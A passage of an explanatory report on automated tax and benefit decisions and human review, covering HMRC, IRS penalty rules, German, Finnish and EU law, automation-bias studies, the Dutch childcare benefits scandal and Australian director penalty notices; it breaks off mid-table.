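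Sharing data can also save honest people paperwork. HMRC's alternative was to ask all claimants to reconfirm their eligibility from time to time. If that took each of the 6.9 million families ten minutes, the total would be 1.15 million hours. The 14,400 families whose payments were wrongly suspended would have had to spend about 80 hours each to match that. But this comparison leaves out the worst part for them, losing the income while they gathered evidence.

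More data can also correct errors. HMRC improved its selection by adding employment, ferry and rail records, and the IRS's fraud filters stop some honest people because pension records arrive too late. The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *IRS Sharing Taxpayer Info With ICE Is a Data Governance Issue* (2026) argues that the real scandal was the neglect of confidentiality, not the sharing itself. It says agencies should exchange data only through narrow, validated processes that outsiders can audit.

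Sharing tax data would be open to objection even if every match were right, because people give tax authorities information under a legal duty and a promise of confidentiality. An immigrant who expects the IRS to pass on her address has a reason to stop filing. If she does, the government loses both the tax and the data. TIGTA didn't examine whether immigrants have stopped filing for this reason. The safety of shared data also depends on the recipient's security, and ICE's had known weaknesses.

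Marks also now expects the child benefit project to save less than the £350 million the government had estimated. One proposal for making up the difference is to search a longer period of travel. That could catch more people who have left, but it would also bring in older records, which families will find harder to explain.

### Which safeguards would have helped?

A minimum standard for match quality would have helped most at the IRS. The program could have rejected requests without a real address, accepted strong matches and sent doubtful ones to an employee. The standard has to be stricter when the consequences are more serious. A weak match may be enough to justify checking another database but not disclosing an address to ICE, because the IRS can't undo the disclosure.

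When the match is right but the data were collected for another purpose, a second source is more useful. PAYE records showed that thousands of the parents who seemed to have left were still working in the UK, and payslips would have shown when Mia earned her money. The second source has to be independent, because a database containing a copy of the same mistake would only appear to confirm it. It may also have gaps. PAYE doesn't cover the self-employed, for example, so a parent missing from its records hasn't necessarily moved abroad.

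Notice before action lets people supply facts that neither source shows. It would have been cheap in the child benefit case. Four more weeks of payments to a family with two children cost about £180 at 2026 rates, so paying all 9,300 ineligible families for those weeks would have cost about £1.7 million, before any recovery. The 14,400 eligible families would have had a month to reply while still receiving payments. The IRS could hardly have given such notice to people under criminal investigation, so the quality of its matching mattered even more.

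Notice gives people little protection, though, if the agency treats silence as agreement. Robodebt's recipients also got a letter first, and the department averaged their pay when they didn't answer. Under HMRC's new process, a family that misses the first letter still loses its payments after a month and its entitlement about a month later. In the early months of the restart, HMRC also phoned and texted families to offer help, and those calls and texts may have reached some who had missed the letter.

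## What does the law say a person must decide?

Some laws make a penalty or assessment invalid unless a person decided or approved it. This gives tax authorities a legal reason to stress that staff made a decision, as HMRC did over child benefit. Other laws let a computer decide alone but set conditions for the system, or give the taxpayer a way to involve an official.

### A supervisor for penalties, unless software set them

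In the United States, a person must approve many tax penalties, though not the underlying tax. Under section 6751(b) of the tax code, the IRS can't assess such a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who first determined it, or a designated higher official, has personally approved it in writing. Congress passed the rule in 1998. According to a 2023 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, the rule arose from a Senate committee's concern that IRS employees were using penalties as bargaining chips. An auditor might, for example, threaten a penalty to get a taxpayer to accept a larger tax bill.

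The law specifically exempts penalties for filing late, paying late, paying too little estimated tax and overstating certain charitable deductions (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2024). It also exempts any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means" (Tax Notes, *Sec. 6751 Procedural requirements*). Both exceptions were still in force in April 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 6751. Procedural requirements*.

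The leading case on the second exception is the Tax Court's 2019 decision in *Walquist v. Commissioner*. The IRS's matching software found that a couple had left compensation off their 2014 return and added a penalty. The court held that the penalty did not need a supervisor's approval because a program had set it without human review, as Fox Rothschild's *Tax Court Holds That Supervisor Approval Requirement Does Not Apply to Penalties* (2019) explains. The judges reasoned that both the test for applying this penalty and its 20% rate are purely mathematical, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Supervisory Review Not Required for Substantial Underpayment Penalty*.

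Suppose a client reports paying $40,000 to a taxpayer named Ruth, and the income isn't on her return. The software calculates $8,000 in extra tax. For most individuals, the penalty applies if the understated tax exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax. Ruth's correct tax is $30,000, so the software adds a penalty of $1,600. But she wouldn't owe the penalty if she had reasonable cause for the mistake and acted in good faith, which the software can't determine.

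If Ruth doesn't reply, the IRS can charge the $1,600 penalty without a supervisor's approval. If she writes that the client's report is wrong and an employee takes on her case, a supervisor has to approve the penalty. IRS lawyers gave this advice in 2023, according to Ezel's *Taxpayer response can trigger supervisory penalty approval*. If the case notes show that a taxpayer replied and an employee was on the case, but not what the taxpayer wrote, the IRS should assume the penalty needs approval unless other evidence suggests otherwise.

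A regulation covering penalties assessed since December 23, 2024 takes much the same approach. A penalty no longer counts as automatic once the taxpayer has challenged it, or the tax it is based on, and an employee has considered the challenge. For this kind of penalty, the exception therefore applies mainly to people who didn't respond, including those who never received the letter.

Under the regulation, any writing that shows the supervisor's assent is enough, even without a signature or particular words, according to the copy on CustomsMobile. A supervisor may therefore satisfy the rule by replying "OK" to an email without opening the file.

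Courts have also disagreed about when a supervisor must approve a penalty. The regulation allows approval at any time before the IRS sends a notice that the taxpayer can challenge in the Tax Court. If there is no such notice, the supervisor can approve the penalty until the IRS assesses it. The deadline is clear, but it lets an auditor raise an unapproved penalty during negotiations, which is close to what the Senate committee wanted to stop.

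### Can software find that someone was careless?

The exception for automatic penalties makes sense if the rule is meant to stop officials from threatening penalties to win concessions, since a program doesn't do this. It makes less sense when the penalty depends on the taxpayer's state of mind.

In *Piper Trucking* (2023), the Tax Court held that a penalty for intentionally disregarding the duty to file wage forms was automatic and needed no supervisor's approval, according to Parker Tax Publishing's *No Supervisory Approval Needed for Assessment of Penalties Under Sec. 6721(e)* (2023). An IRS program that compares employers' wage reports had assessed the penalty. The IRS can thus use the program to penalize an employer for intentional disregard without a supervisor approving the penalty.

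Journal of Accountancy's *IRS managerial approval requirements for penalties* reports that IRS guidance suggests a supervisor should approve the penalty for fraudulently failing to file, even though the law explicitly exempts the section of the code containing that penalty from the approval requirement.

Negligence falls between these cases. In an older post, the National Taxpayer Advocate questioned whether a computer can calculate a penalty based on negligence, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service page sets out her view that such penalties should always need a supervisor's approval. Her objection is persuasive because software can establish that $40,000 is missing from Ruth's return, but not whether she was careless or the client had sent the form to her old address.

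### Germany lets the computer assess the tax

German law has allowed fully automated tax assessment since January 1, 2017. Under section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, the tax authorities can issue, correct or withdraw an assessment entirely by computer unless something in the case calls for an official. University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems* describes the power as covering the administrative acts in the assessment procedure. Lawyers usually think of an official decision as an act of will, so the Code treats the authority as having formed that will when the computer finishes processing.

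In return, section 88(5) sets minimum conditions for the risk management system, the software that decides which returns need further checks. An English translation published by juris, a German legal information company, lists four:

- the system must pick enough cases at random for officials to review in full
- officials must review the cases that the system flags
- officials must be able to pull out any other case for a full review
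- the authority must regularly check whether the system is achieving its aims

The translation dates from 2017, but Omnilex's *Abgabenordnung (AO)* (1976), the German text as amended to February 2026, still contains the four conditions.

Random selection shows what the software misses, as the IRS's random research audits do. The Code doesn't define how many cases are enough. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), by the audit court of the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz), reports that the state's tax administration cut the required share of randomly selected cases from 3% to 2% from tax year 2018, the level in the other states. It adds that officials reviewing these cases must look beyond the points the software flagged.

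At 2%, an office with 50,000 returns would read 1,000 in full. If officials found significant errors in 50 of the 1,000 that the software had missed, the office could estimate that it misses such errors in about 5% of returns (roughly 4% to 6.5%). That is precise enough to judge whether the system as a whole works, but estimates for small groups would be much less precise, such as for the few dozen people in the sample who changed jobs and moved abroad in the same year.

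The public can't check any of this, because the law forbids publishing details of the system if doing so could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. A tax evader who knew the thresholds could stay just below them. But the secrecy also means that honest taxpayers and researchers have to rely on the authority's account of how well the system works. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a chapter in a book on AI regulation, notes both this secrecy and the duty to check flagged cases manually.

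### A box on the form that brings in an official

A German taxpayer can use the tax return to ask for an official to handle the case. Under section 150(7), any return that could lead to a fully automated assessment must have a field where taxpayers can give information that they think calls for an official. Entering such information counts as a reason for an official to handle the case.

This is more useful than a right to object afterwards, because the official can look at the problem before there is a tax bill. But the taxpayer has to know about the problem when filing. For example, a pensioner might enter a pension of €14,000 when his pension fund has reported €15,000. He can explain the fund's mistake in the field if he knows about it, but otherwise the software may use the fund's figure.

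The law makes this easier to automate in two ways. First, it treats data from employers, pension funds and other bodies with a reporting duty as if the taxpayer had supplied them, unless the taxpayer says otherwise in the designated field. Second, under section 91(2a), which is not in the 2017 translation, the authority should normally skip the hearing when it replaces the taxpayer's figure with such data. The authority must note the change in the assessment. Karl may therefore learn of the extra €1,000 only from his tax bill, and he then has a month to object.

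The reporting body must also tell the taxpayer what it has sent, so a careful person could compare the figures before filing. In Dana's case, the bank had attached her number to her father's account. An equivalent rule would have helped only if the bank had written to her, because a letter to her father would have looked correct to him.

### When the statute says "an officer"

German lawmakers authorized automated tax decisions before the tax authorities began to make them. In the United Kingdom, the law predates the computers and gives many tax powers to "an officer", so taxpayers began to argue that a notice or penalty issued without an officer's involvement was invalid.

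The law makes late-filing penalties of £10 a day payable only if HMRC decides that they should be. Keith Donaldson, who had filed late, argued that HMRC had to make that decision about him individually. HMRC had instead decided in advance to charge everyone whose return was more than three months late. The Court of Appeal ruled in *Donaldson v HMRC* (2016) that this general decision was enough, even though a person had made it years earlier without considering his case.

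In *Khan Properties* (2017), a tribunal cancelled a company's penalty because a computer, not an officer, had set it. But in *Rogers and Shaw* (2019), a higher tribunal sided with HMRC and held that a notice telling someone to file a return doesn't have to identify an officer.

Parliament ended most of this argument with section 103 of the Finance Act 2020. It lets HMRC do by computer anything that tax law allows an officer to do, including notices to file, corrections, assessments and penalties. The section applies as if it had always been law, except where a court or tribunal had ruled against HMRC on this ground before March 11, 2020 and the ruling still stood. Without this retrospective effect, HMRC could have faced claims over a very large number of old penalties, many for returns that really were late. But it also took an argument away from people who hadn't yet reached a tribunal.

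Section 103 settles who may act, but arguably not what HMRC must know or believe before acting. Nathwani points out that some powers depend on judgment. To end an enquiry into a return, HMRC must issue a notice stating an officer's opinion on whether the return needs amending. An officer may also correct a return if they have reason to believe it is wrong in light of other information. A program can compare two figures and send a notice, but it is less clear that a high risk score amounts to an opinion or a reason to believe. Nathwani wants Parliament to authorise AI decisions expressly so that nobody can challenge them on these grounds.

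### Is a letter a decision if nobody made up their mind?

An Australian court faced a similar question in a case where the tax office was the one disputing its own letter. In December 2014, the office sent a man named Pintarich a letter that accepted a lump sum of about A$839,000 for his outstanding account and said the sum included interest. He paid it, but the office later told him the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest.

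In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges held that a letter sent to Pintarich wasn't a decision to cancel the interest he owed. An official had typed details into a system that produced the letter from a template, and hadn't seen it before it went out. The two judges said a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of that conclusion. The letter was an outward sign, but no official had concluded that the interest should be cancelled.

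The third judge, Duncan Kerr, disagreed. He argued that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with technology, since agencies increasingly automate work that officials used to do. A person who receives an official letter generally can't tell whether anyone thought about it, and Pintarich had arranged his finances around the letter he received.

The majority's rule could also make it harder to challenge an automated refusal, because a court may have nothing to review if nobody has made a decision. But the ruling may not cover programs that an agency designed to decide cases. The judges weren't considering such a program, since the official in Pintarich's case had never meant the system to cancel the interest. A legislature can avoid the problem, as Germany's did, by providing that the machine's output counts as the authority's decision.

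Together with *Donaldson*, the case leaves taxpayers in a weak position. The Australian tax office won because its official hadn't made a decision, while in *Donaldson* it was enough for HMRC that its officials had decided in advance for everyone.

### Finland stops to write a law

In 2019, a deputy of Finland's Parliamentary Ombudsman, who oversees whether officials act lawfully, criticised the tax administration for deciding large numbers of cases automatically without a proper legal basis. Finland's constitution requires any use of public power to be based on an Act of Parliament and makes each official responsible for the lawfulness of their own actions. If no official had handled an assessment, it wasn't clear who was responsible for it.

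The Finnish parliament responded with general rules for all public authorities, in force since May 2023. An authority may automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgment, or if an official has already made any judgment it needs. The program must follow rules that people have written in advance, which excludes machine-learning models. Someone who disagrees with the outcome must be able to request a correction free of charge, and a person must handle the request. The authority must also publish a formal decision to put the system into use, so that somebody is answerable for it.

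Finland's rules are stricter than Germany's in that they don't allow a learned model to make the decision itself, though the tax administration can still use one to choose cases for officials. Germany requires a review of the system but doesn't limit the kind of software that may produce an assessment. On Dana's return, a Finnish computer could correct her addition but couldn't refuse a deduction on the grounds that a model rated it unlikely.

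### The European right not to face a machine alone

Germany and Finland both had to write their rules within the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects, as a tax assessment does, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The right has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. Tax authorities rely on the third. People who face a decision based on contract or consent have at least the right to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the result. Where a national law authorises the decision, the GDPR requires that law to include suitable safeguards but does not specify them, so Germany can offer a field on the form while Finland offers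 a free correction by a person.

Article 22 protects people but not companies. In Germany, section 2a of the Fiscal Code extends the GDPR's rules to information about companies and the dead. The United Kingdom has loosened its rules since leaving the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits solely automated decisions with safeguards, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so a decision should still count as solely automated if a clerk merely clicks to confirm the output.

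Most machine-learning models in tax only produce a risk score, though, and whether Article 22 applies to that score depends on what counts as a decision.

### Is a risk score already a decision?

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave a broad answer for credit scores in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the company about her score, and it gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

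The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise, the woman would have had no way to get the score explained, because the bank that refused her the loan couldn't explain it, and SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, could say that it had decided nothing.

Tax risk scoring shares several features with this case. *Tax compliance and privacy rights in profiling and automated decision making* (Scarcella, 2019) shows that it fits the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone. The definition gives a person's economic situation as an example, and a check on declared income evaluates that. But the paper was written four years before *SCHUFA*, and profiling doesn't trigger Article 22 unless there is also a decision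 with serious effects.

One argument for treating the score as a decision is based on its consequences. If a tax authority audited nearly everyone above a certain score and froze their refunds, an official's signature on the letter would change little. Luis, who lives in the United States and can't use the GDPR, would wait months for his credit because a system had ranked his return above the cut-off. For a low-income family, that delay is at least as serious as losing a loan.

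The best counterargument is that selection for an audit doesn't itself change what the taxpayer owes, and a tax authority may examine anyone's return. The gap that worried the court is also smaller here, because the tax authority both produces the score and acts on it, so it can't send the taxpayer to someone else for an explanation. A right to know why one was selected could also help evaders avoid selection. The GDPR allows countries to restrict some data rights for tax purposes, and its preamble says the law may authorise automated decisions to monitor tax evasion.

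Whether officials draw strongly on a score is partly a matter of fact. IRS employees selected only about half of the large partnership returns they classified. If a European authority had a similar record, its scores would look like advice. If its officials opened audits on nearly every return with a high score, it would be hard to distinguish those scores from the one in SCHUFA. An authority that doesn't record how often officials depart from the score can't show how much they rely on it.

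The more convincing position is that a score counts as a decision when it stops a payment without any real choice by an official, and usually not when it only refers a case to an official. This would restrict tax authorities less than it may seem, because they could still use such scores if the legislature authorised them and added safeguards, as Germany has already done for assessments.

### A lighter regime for tax under the AI Act

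The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to high-risk systems, which must, among other things, allow people to understand, oversee and override them. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include assessing tax or choosing whom to audit. It does include several uses in law enforcement, but the preamble says that systems meant for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities don't belong in that category.

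The stricter rules can still apply when a tax authority investigates crime or, if it also pays essential public benefits, when it evaluates whether people are entitled to them. The same model could therefore be subject to different duties depending on whether an authority uses it to check a deduction or to build a criminal case.

Ordinary tax automation mostly falls outside the Act. The Act's definition of an AI system isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, such as a program that counts days and charges a penalty. An authority may therefore avoid the Act's duties by using simple rules, however many cases those rules decide. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers automated decisions regardless of the technology.

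### Approval, request and review

The legal requirements fall into three kinds, and one country can use more than one of them.

| What the law requires | Where | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A person must approve the outcome or examine the case | US penalties that software didn't set; flagged returns in Germany | It doesn't reach the cases that software handles alone |
| A person must be available on request | The field on German returns; free correction in Finland; US penalties that a taxpayer challenges; human intervention under Article 22 where the basis is contract or consent | The taxpayer has to notice the problem and act |
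| Someone must review the system | Random checks and regular reviews in Germany; the published decision to use a system in Finland; high-risk systems under the AI Act | It doesn't by itself correct anyone's tax |

Section 103 in the United Kingdom removes the need for an officer without adding a safeguard of its own, so it fits none of these categories. A British taxpayer has to rely on the right of appeal and data protection law for protection.

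The German rules show why a legislature might want all three routes to human review. Mandatory review covers returns that the software flags, the field on the form covers problems that only the taxpayer knows about, and random checks can reveal errors that neither flagged. The American penalty rule, section 6751(b), has no equivalent of the random check. If software wrongly penalised 10,000 people who didn't reply, the rule wouldn't require anyone to read any of their files.

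## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A law requiring an official to approve a decision doesn't ensure that the official will notice when the decision is wrong. Reviewers catch some of a system's mistakes, miss others, and introduce new ones by overruling the system when it is right. How often each happens depends heavily on the reviewers' working conditions.

### What a reviewer needs

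An IRS employee with three minutes to review the flag on Luis's return would probably look at the same outdated custody record that triggered it and refuse the credit without checking whether the record is accurate. She would need independent evidence, such as his son's school records, and enough time to read it. She would also need to know that the custody record triggered the flag, or she might spend her time checking Luis's wages.

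A reviewer who finds a mistake must also have the authority to correct it. Assessors in Australia use a government tool to work out how much home care older people should get. The tool often underestimates people's needs, and the assessors aren't allowed to correct its results, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report by Tin Tức on research by Australia's Centre for Public Integrity.

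Overruling the system shouldn't be riskier or more work for the reviewer than agreeing with it. An employee who releases a refund that turns out to be fraudulent has her name on the release, but if she leaves an honest person's refund frozen, that person may never complain, and nobody will ask her about it. Requiring a written justification for every override, but none for agreement, gives her another reason to leave the flag in place.

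### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, cites research in which time pressure and complex tasks made the bias worse, while being accountable to others for a decision reduced it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment.

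Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested how people use such advice in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that it came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. This result doesn't show that participants checked the advice well.

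The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence and found it with both kinds of advice. In the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, they found neither bias. They suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

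Selective adherence could lead to unequal outcomes between groups even if the software treats them alike. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups. If reviewers clear 60 in the first group and 40 in the second, 40 people in the first group and 60 in the second remain wrongly flagged.

Other experiments suggest that people can also underuse good advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes one laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In another, people who received advice were more accurate than those who had none but less accurate than the algorithm alone, so on average they would have done better to follow it every time.

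Officials at work sometimes do better than laboratory participants. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could consult information beyond the score, which many laboratory participants can't do.

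### Does it help to show reviewers the evidence?

The most relevant recent experiment for tax involves default judgments, in which a court rules against someone who didn't respond to a lawsuit. They resemble default audits because in both cases nobody has argued the other side. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helps court staff check whether a case file meets the legal requirements. The assistant makes a recommendation and cites passages and tables in the file. In a simulated court, it raised reviewers' average accuracy on these requirements by 6.0% and cut their review time by more than 25%. Its recommendations were about equally accurate whatever race or gender the defendant's name suggested.

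The citations probably matter because a reviewer can open the cited page and check the recommendation. An explanation of how a model calculated its score is harder to check, and older studies found that such explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. Explanations that show a model's bias may help reviewers make fairer decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants judged parole cases alone, with AI advice, and with advice plus a visual explanation of the AI's bias. The explanations made their decisions fairer.

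Even if the assistant's citations are good, a reviewer has to read the rest of the file to find a document it overlooked. The same problem could arise with the IRS's planned agent, which would summarise taxpayers' replies for employees. *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the British public sector, describes a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary was completely different from the original. She noticed only because she read the summary, and the interviewee said that the person might otherwise not have received the right care plan.

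Karl Hopkins, who works in the UK public sector, argues in GovInsider's *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* that a plausible summary can change the meaning of the whole record. Later officials rely on the summary without knowing what it left out. A reviewer may weigh it carefully and still get the case wrong.

### Can human review make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case against relying on human reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green surveyed 41 policies, including laws, official guidance and documents for particular risk-scoring tools. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", though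 none of those seven defines the word precisely.

His first objection is that people can't reliably do what these policies require. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule advice to release a defendant, and several studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The job is also contradictory, because an agency adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff, then asks those staff to find the algorithm's mistakes.

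Green's second objection is that human review can give a flawed system legitimacy. If officials believe that a reviewer will catch the errors, they have less reason to ask whether the system is good enough to use. When something goes wrong, they can blame the reviewer. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would make agencies justify an algorithm publicly before using it, and show evidence that any planned human review works.

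Some reviewers do catch errors, as the Allegheny staff did. Green acknowledges that study but gives more weight to the larger body of contrary evidence. *Man and machine* also cites a 2025 finding that some judges outperform algorithmic recommendations, so average results can hide reviewers whose overrides improve decisions.

Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A reviewer of such a prediction can't look up the answer and often has little information that the algorithm lacks. Tax review usually concerns something that has already happened, such as where Luis's son lived last year, and the employee can ask for proof. Green's first objection is therefore weaker for a reviewer who collects new evidence than for one who only second-guesses a risk score.

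Local knowledge can help too, though the evidence is indirect. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which timely completion fell by 5 percentage points when an algorithm, rather than managers, assigned cases. The experiment tested who should assign work, not who catches errors, but it shows that officials' discretion can be useful even when it looks arbitrary from outside.

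Another reply is that review has purposes besides accuracy. A taxpayer may reasonably want a person to hear her explanation, and Green accepts that some decisions need human judgment about individual circumstances. He doesn't propose that governments let algorithms decide alone.

None of these replies fully answers his second objection. HMRC truthfully told auditors that its staff had suspended child benefit payments manually, but thousands of eligible families still lost their payments. There is also too little evidence from real offices to tell how common such failures are. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment service's system, notes that researchers still know little about how public-sector AI behaves within the organisations that use it.

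### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch tax authority also pays childcare benefit, which covers much of the cost of registered childcare for working parents. It pays in advance and calculates the final amount after the year ends, so a parent may have to repay some of the money.

From 2013, the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk of error. The developers had trained it on past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. Applications with the highest scores went to an official for manual review. Under this design, the score was only a recommendation to the official, who made the decision.

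But Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials weren't told why an application had received a high score. They didn't know whether the reason was the parent's income, the hours of childcare or something else. They could ask the parent for contracts, invoices and bank statements, but they couldn't check whether the reason for the score was sound. They also couldn't see that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

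The Dutch data protection authority reported in July 2020 that using nationality as a risk indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, because the tax authority could have assessed the risk without it. The tax authority had also unlawfully kept data on the dual nationality of about 1.4 million people and used nationality when looking for organised fraud. It had stopped using nationality in the risk model in October 2018. The regulator fined it €2.75 million in December 2021, and a further €3.7 million in April 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

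The model helps explain who came under suspicion, but the severity of the consequences came largely from the law as the tax authority and the courts applied it. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, she could lose the benefit for the whole year. Suppose a year's childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000 and the parent had to pay €2,000. If she could prove only €1,800 of that, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this approach for years before abandoning it in October 2019.

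Management made things worse. After a well-publicised fraud in 2013, politicians pressed the authority to be tougher. Its fraud teams investigated childcare agencies and stopped payments to every parent who used a suspect agency, including about 300 families in a single case. The authority also refused normal repayment plans to parents it accused, often with little evidence, of deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence. Investigators, not the risk model, chose these agencies and so brought many of the worst-treated families under suspicion.

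In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that the authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned in January 2021. It had promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, and tens of thousands have since qualified for compensation.

A fairer model would have changed which parents came under suspicion, but a parent with a €200 gap would still have owed €10,000. Explaining each score to the officials might have exposed the use of nationality sooner. It wouldn't have let them reduce the debt, because the authority's reading of the law left them little discretion.

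### What does an official's signature prove?

Courts in India have dealt with tax decisions that relied on rulings that did not exist. According to Mint's *How AI is reshaping tax scrutiny*, courts there warn that human judgment remains indispensable as tax authorities adopt generative AI.

The clearest example is *KMG Wires v National Faceless Assessment Centre*, which the Bombay High Court decided in October 2025. The centre assesses taxpayers online, without meeting them. An officer raised a company's assessed income from about ₹31 million to ₹279 million, relying on three court decisions that didn't exist. He also treated a supplier as unresponsive, although it had answered an inquiry with documents. The High Court set the assessment aside, ordered a new one, and warned officers not to use a system's results without verifying them.

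A similar mistake had already occurred one level higher, at a tribunal that exists partly to catch the tax department's errors. In December 2024, the Bengaluru bench of the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal, which hears taxpayers' appeals, ruled against the taxpayer in the *Buckeye Trust* case and cited judgments that didn't exist. It soon withdrew the order.

In both cases, an official signed the decision, evidently without looking up the citations. A signature shows who is responsible, which matters when someone wants to challenge the result, but it doesn't show that the official checked the reasoning. The invented cases resemble chatbot output, though they don't prove that a chatbot wrote the orders.

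Such errors are also unusually easy to find, because anyone can search for a cited case and see that it doesn't exist. Overlooking the supplier's reply is more worrying, because only someone who knew about the reply could tell that the officer had missed it. A taxpayer who didn't know about it would have had no reason to complain.

### 84,000 notices in a year

In Australia, the argument is about whether officials could have considered each case at all. If a company doesn't pay certain taxes or its employees' retirement contributions, its directors can become personally liable. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) recovers the money by sending them a director penalty notice. It issued more than 84,000 notices in 2024–25, to directors of about 64,000 companies, according to the Tax Ombudsman's *ATO’s administration of Director Penalty Notices*.

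The Ombudsman puts the increase at 136%. A law firm's count of 26,702 notices for the previous year would make it about 215%. The percentages may differ because the two counts cover different things. On either figure, the number of notices the ATO issued more than doubled in a year.

The ATO denies that it uses AI to make compliance decisions or determine what a taxpayer owes (Santhebennur, 2026, *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations*). A senior official told Parliament that the office has used "what would be described as AI for decades", but separately from its data matching. The same article cites a tax specialist who questioned how the ATO could issue so many notices in one year. Nitin Saby, whose firm handles four or five such cases a week, asks why the ATO sends them in bulk (Santhebennur, 2026, *‘Why are we doing DPNs in bulk?’*). He has a commercial interest in these disputes,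 but he also sees the notices that go wrong.

Both sides could be right, because automation can work without AI, as the ATO explains in its AI transparency statement. A fixed rule could find every company with an overdue debt and generate a notice to each director, and the ATO's denial would still be true. The question for a director is whether a person considered her case, regardless of whether the software that picked her was AI.

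The number of notices doesn't settle this either. If an official spent half an hour on each, 84,000 notices would take 42,000 hours, or about 25 full-time employees, which a large tax office could spare. At two minutes each, fewer than two employees could approve them all. Nobody outside the ATO can tell which is closer to the truth without knowing how long officials spend on each notice and what they look at.

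Some errors suggest that at least part of the process lacks a basic check. *A resourcing shift in the ATO?* (Butler, O'Connell and Gamble, 2025) reports that the ATO has sent notices for companies that had already entered external administration, in which an outsider takes control. If a company's tax was due on April 28 and an administrator took over on April 10, the directors no longer had a duty to make the company pay, so they owe no penalty. But a system that checks only the due date and the unpaid balance would send a notice anyway. An official who compared the two dates would see the mistake in seconds.

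The three lawyers, whose firm represents directors, think automation may explain both these errors and the shortage of staff to correct them. In some cases, the ATO left the false debt on a director's account for more than 12 months after learning of it, and often used the director's tax refunds to pay it. The ATO has recently begun to withdraw such notices and return the refunds.

Notices are a small part of the ATO's contact with people in debt. Its debt-collection contacts with small businesses rose from 4.1 million in 2018–19 to 17 million in 2024–25, according to Mondaq's *The ATO’s Firmer Approach To Small Business Debt Collection*. At that volume, officials could give few contacts individual attention, and most probably don't need it. Officials have more reason to review a notice that makes someone personally liable for a company's debt than a reminder.

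The Tax Ombudsman is now reviewing the notices. The review's *Terms of reference* cover how the ATO selects cases and whether it considers directors' circumstances, such as illness or being forced by a partner to become a director. The report should appear by April 2027.

### What override rates and appeals can reveal

A tax authority can count how often its reviewers overrule a system, and some European guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is automated in practice. But the override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose three teams each review 1,000 flags, of which 200 are wrong.

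| | Flags overturned | Wrong flags overturned | Correct flags overturned | Mistakes left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 200 | 160 | 40 | 80 |
| Team B | 200 | 40 | 160 | 320 |
| Team C | 20 | 20 | 0 | 180 |

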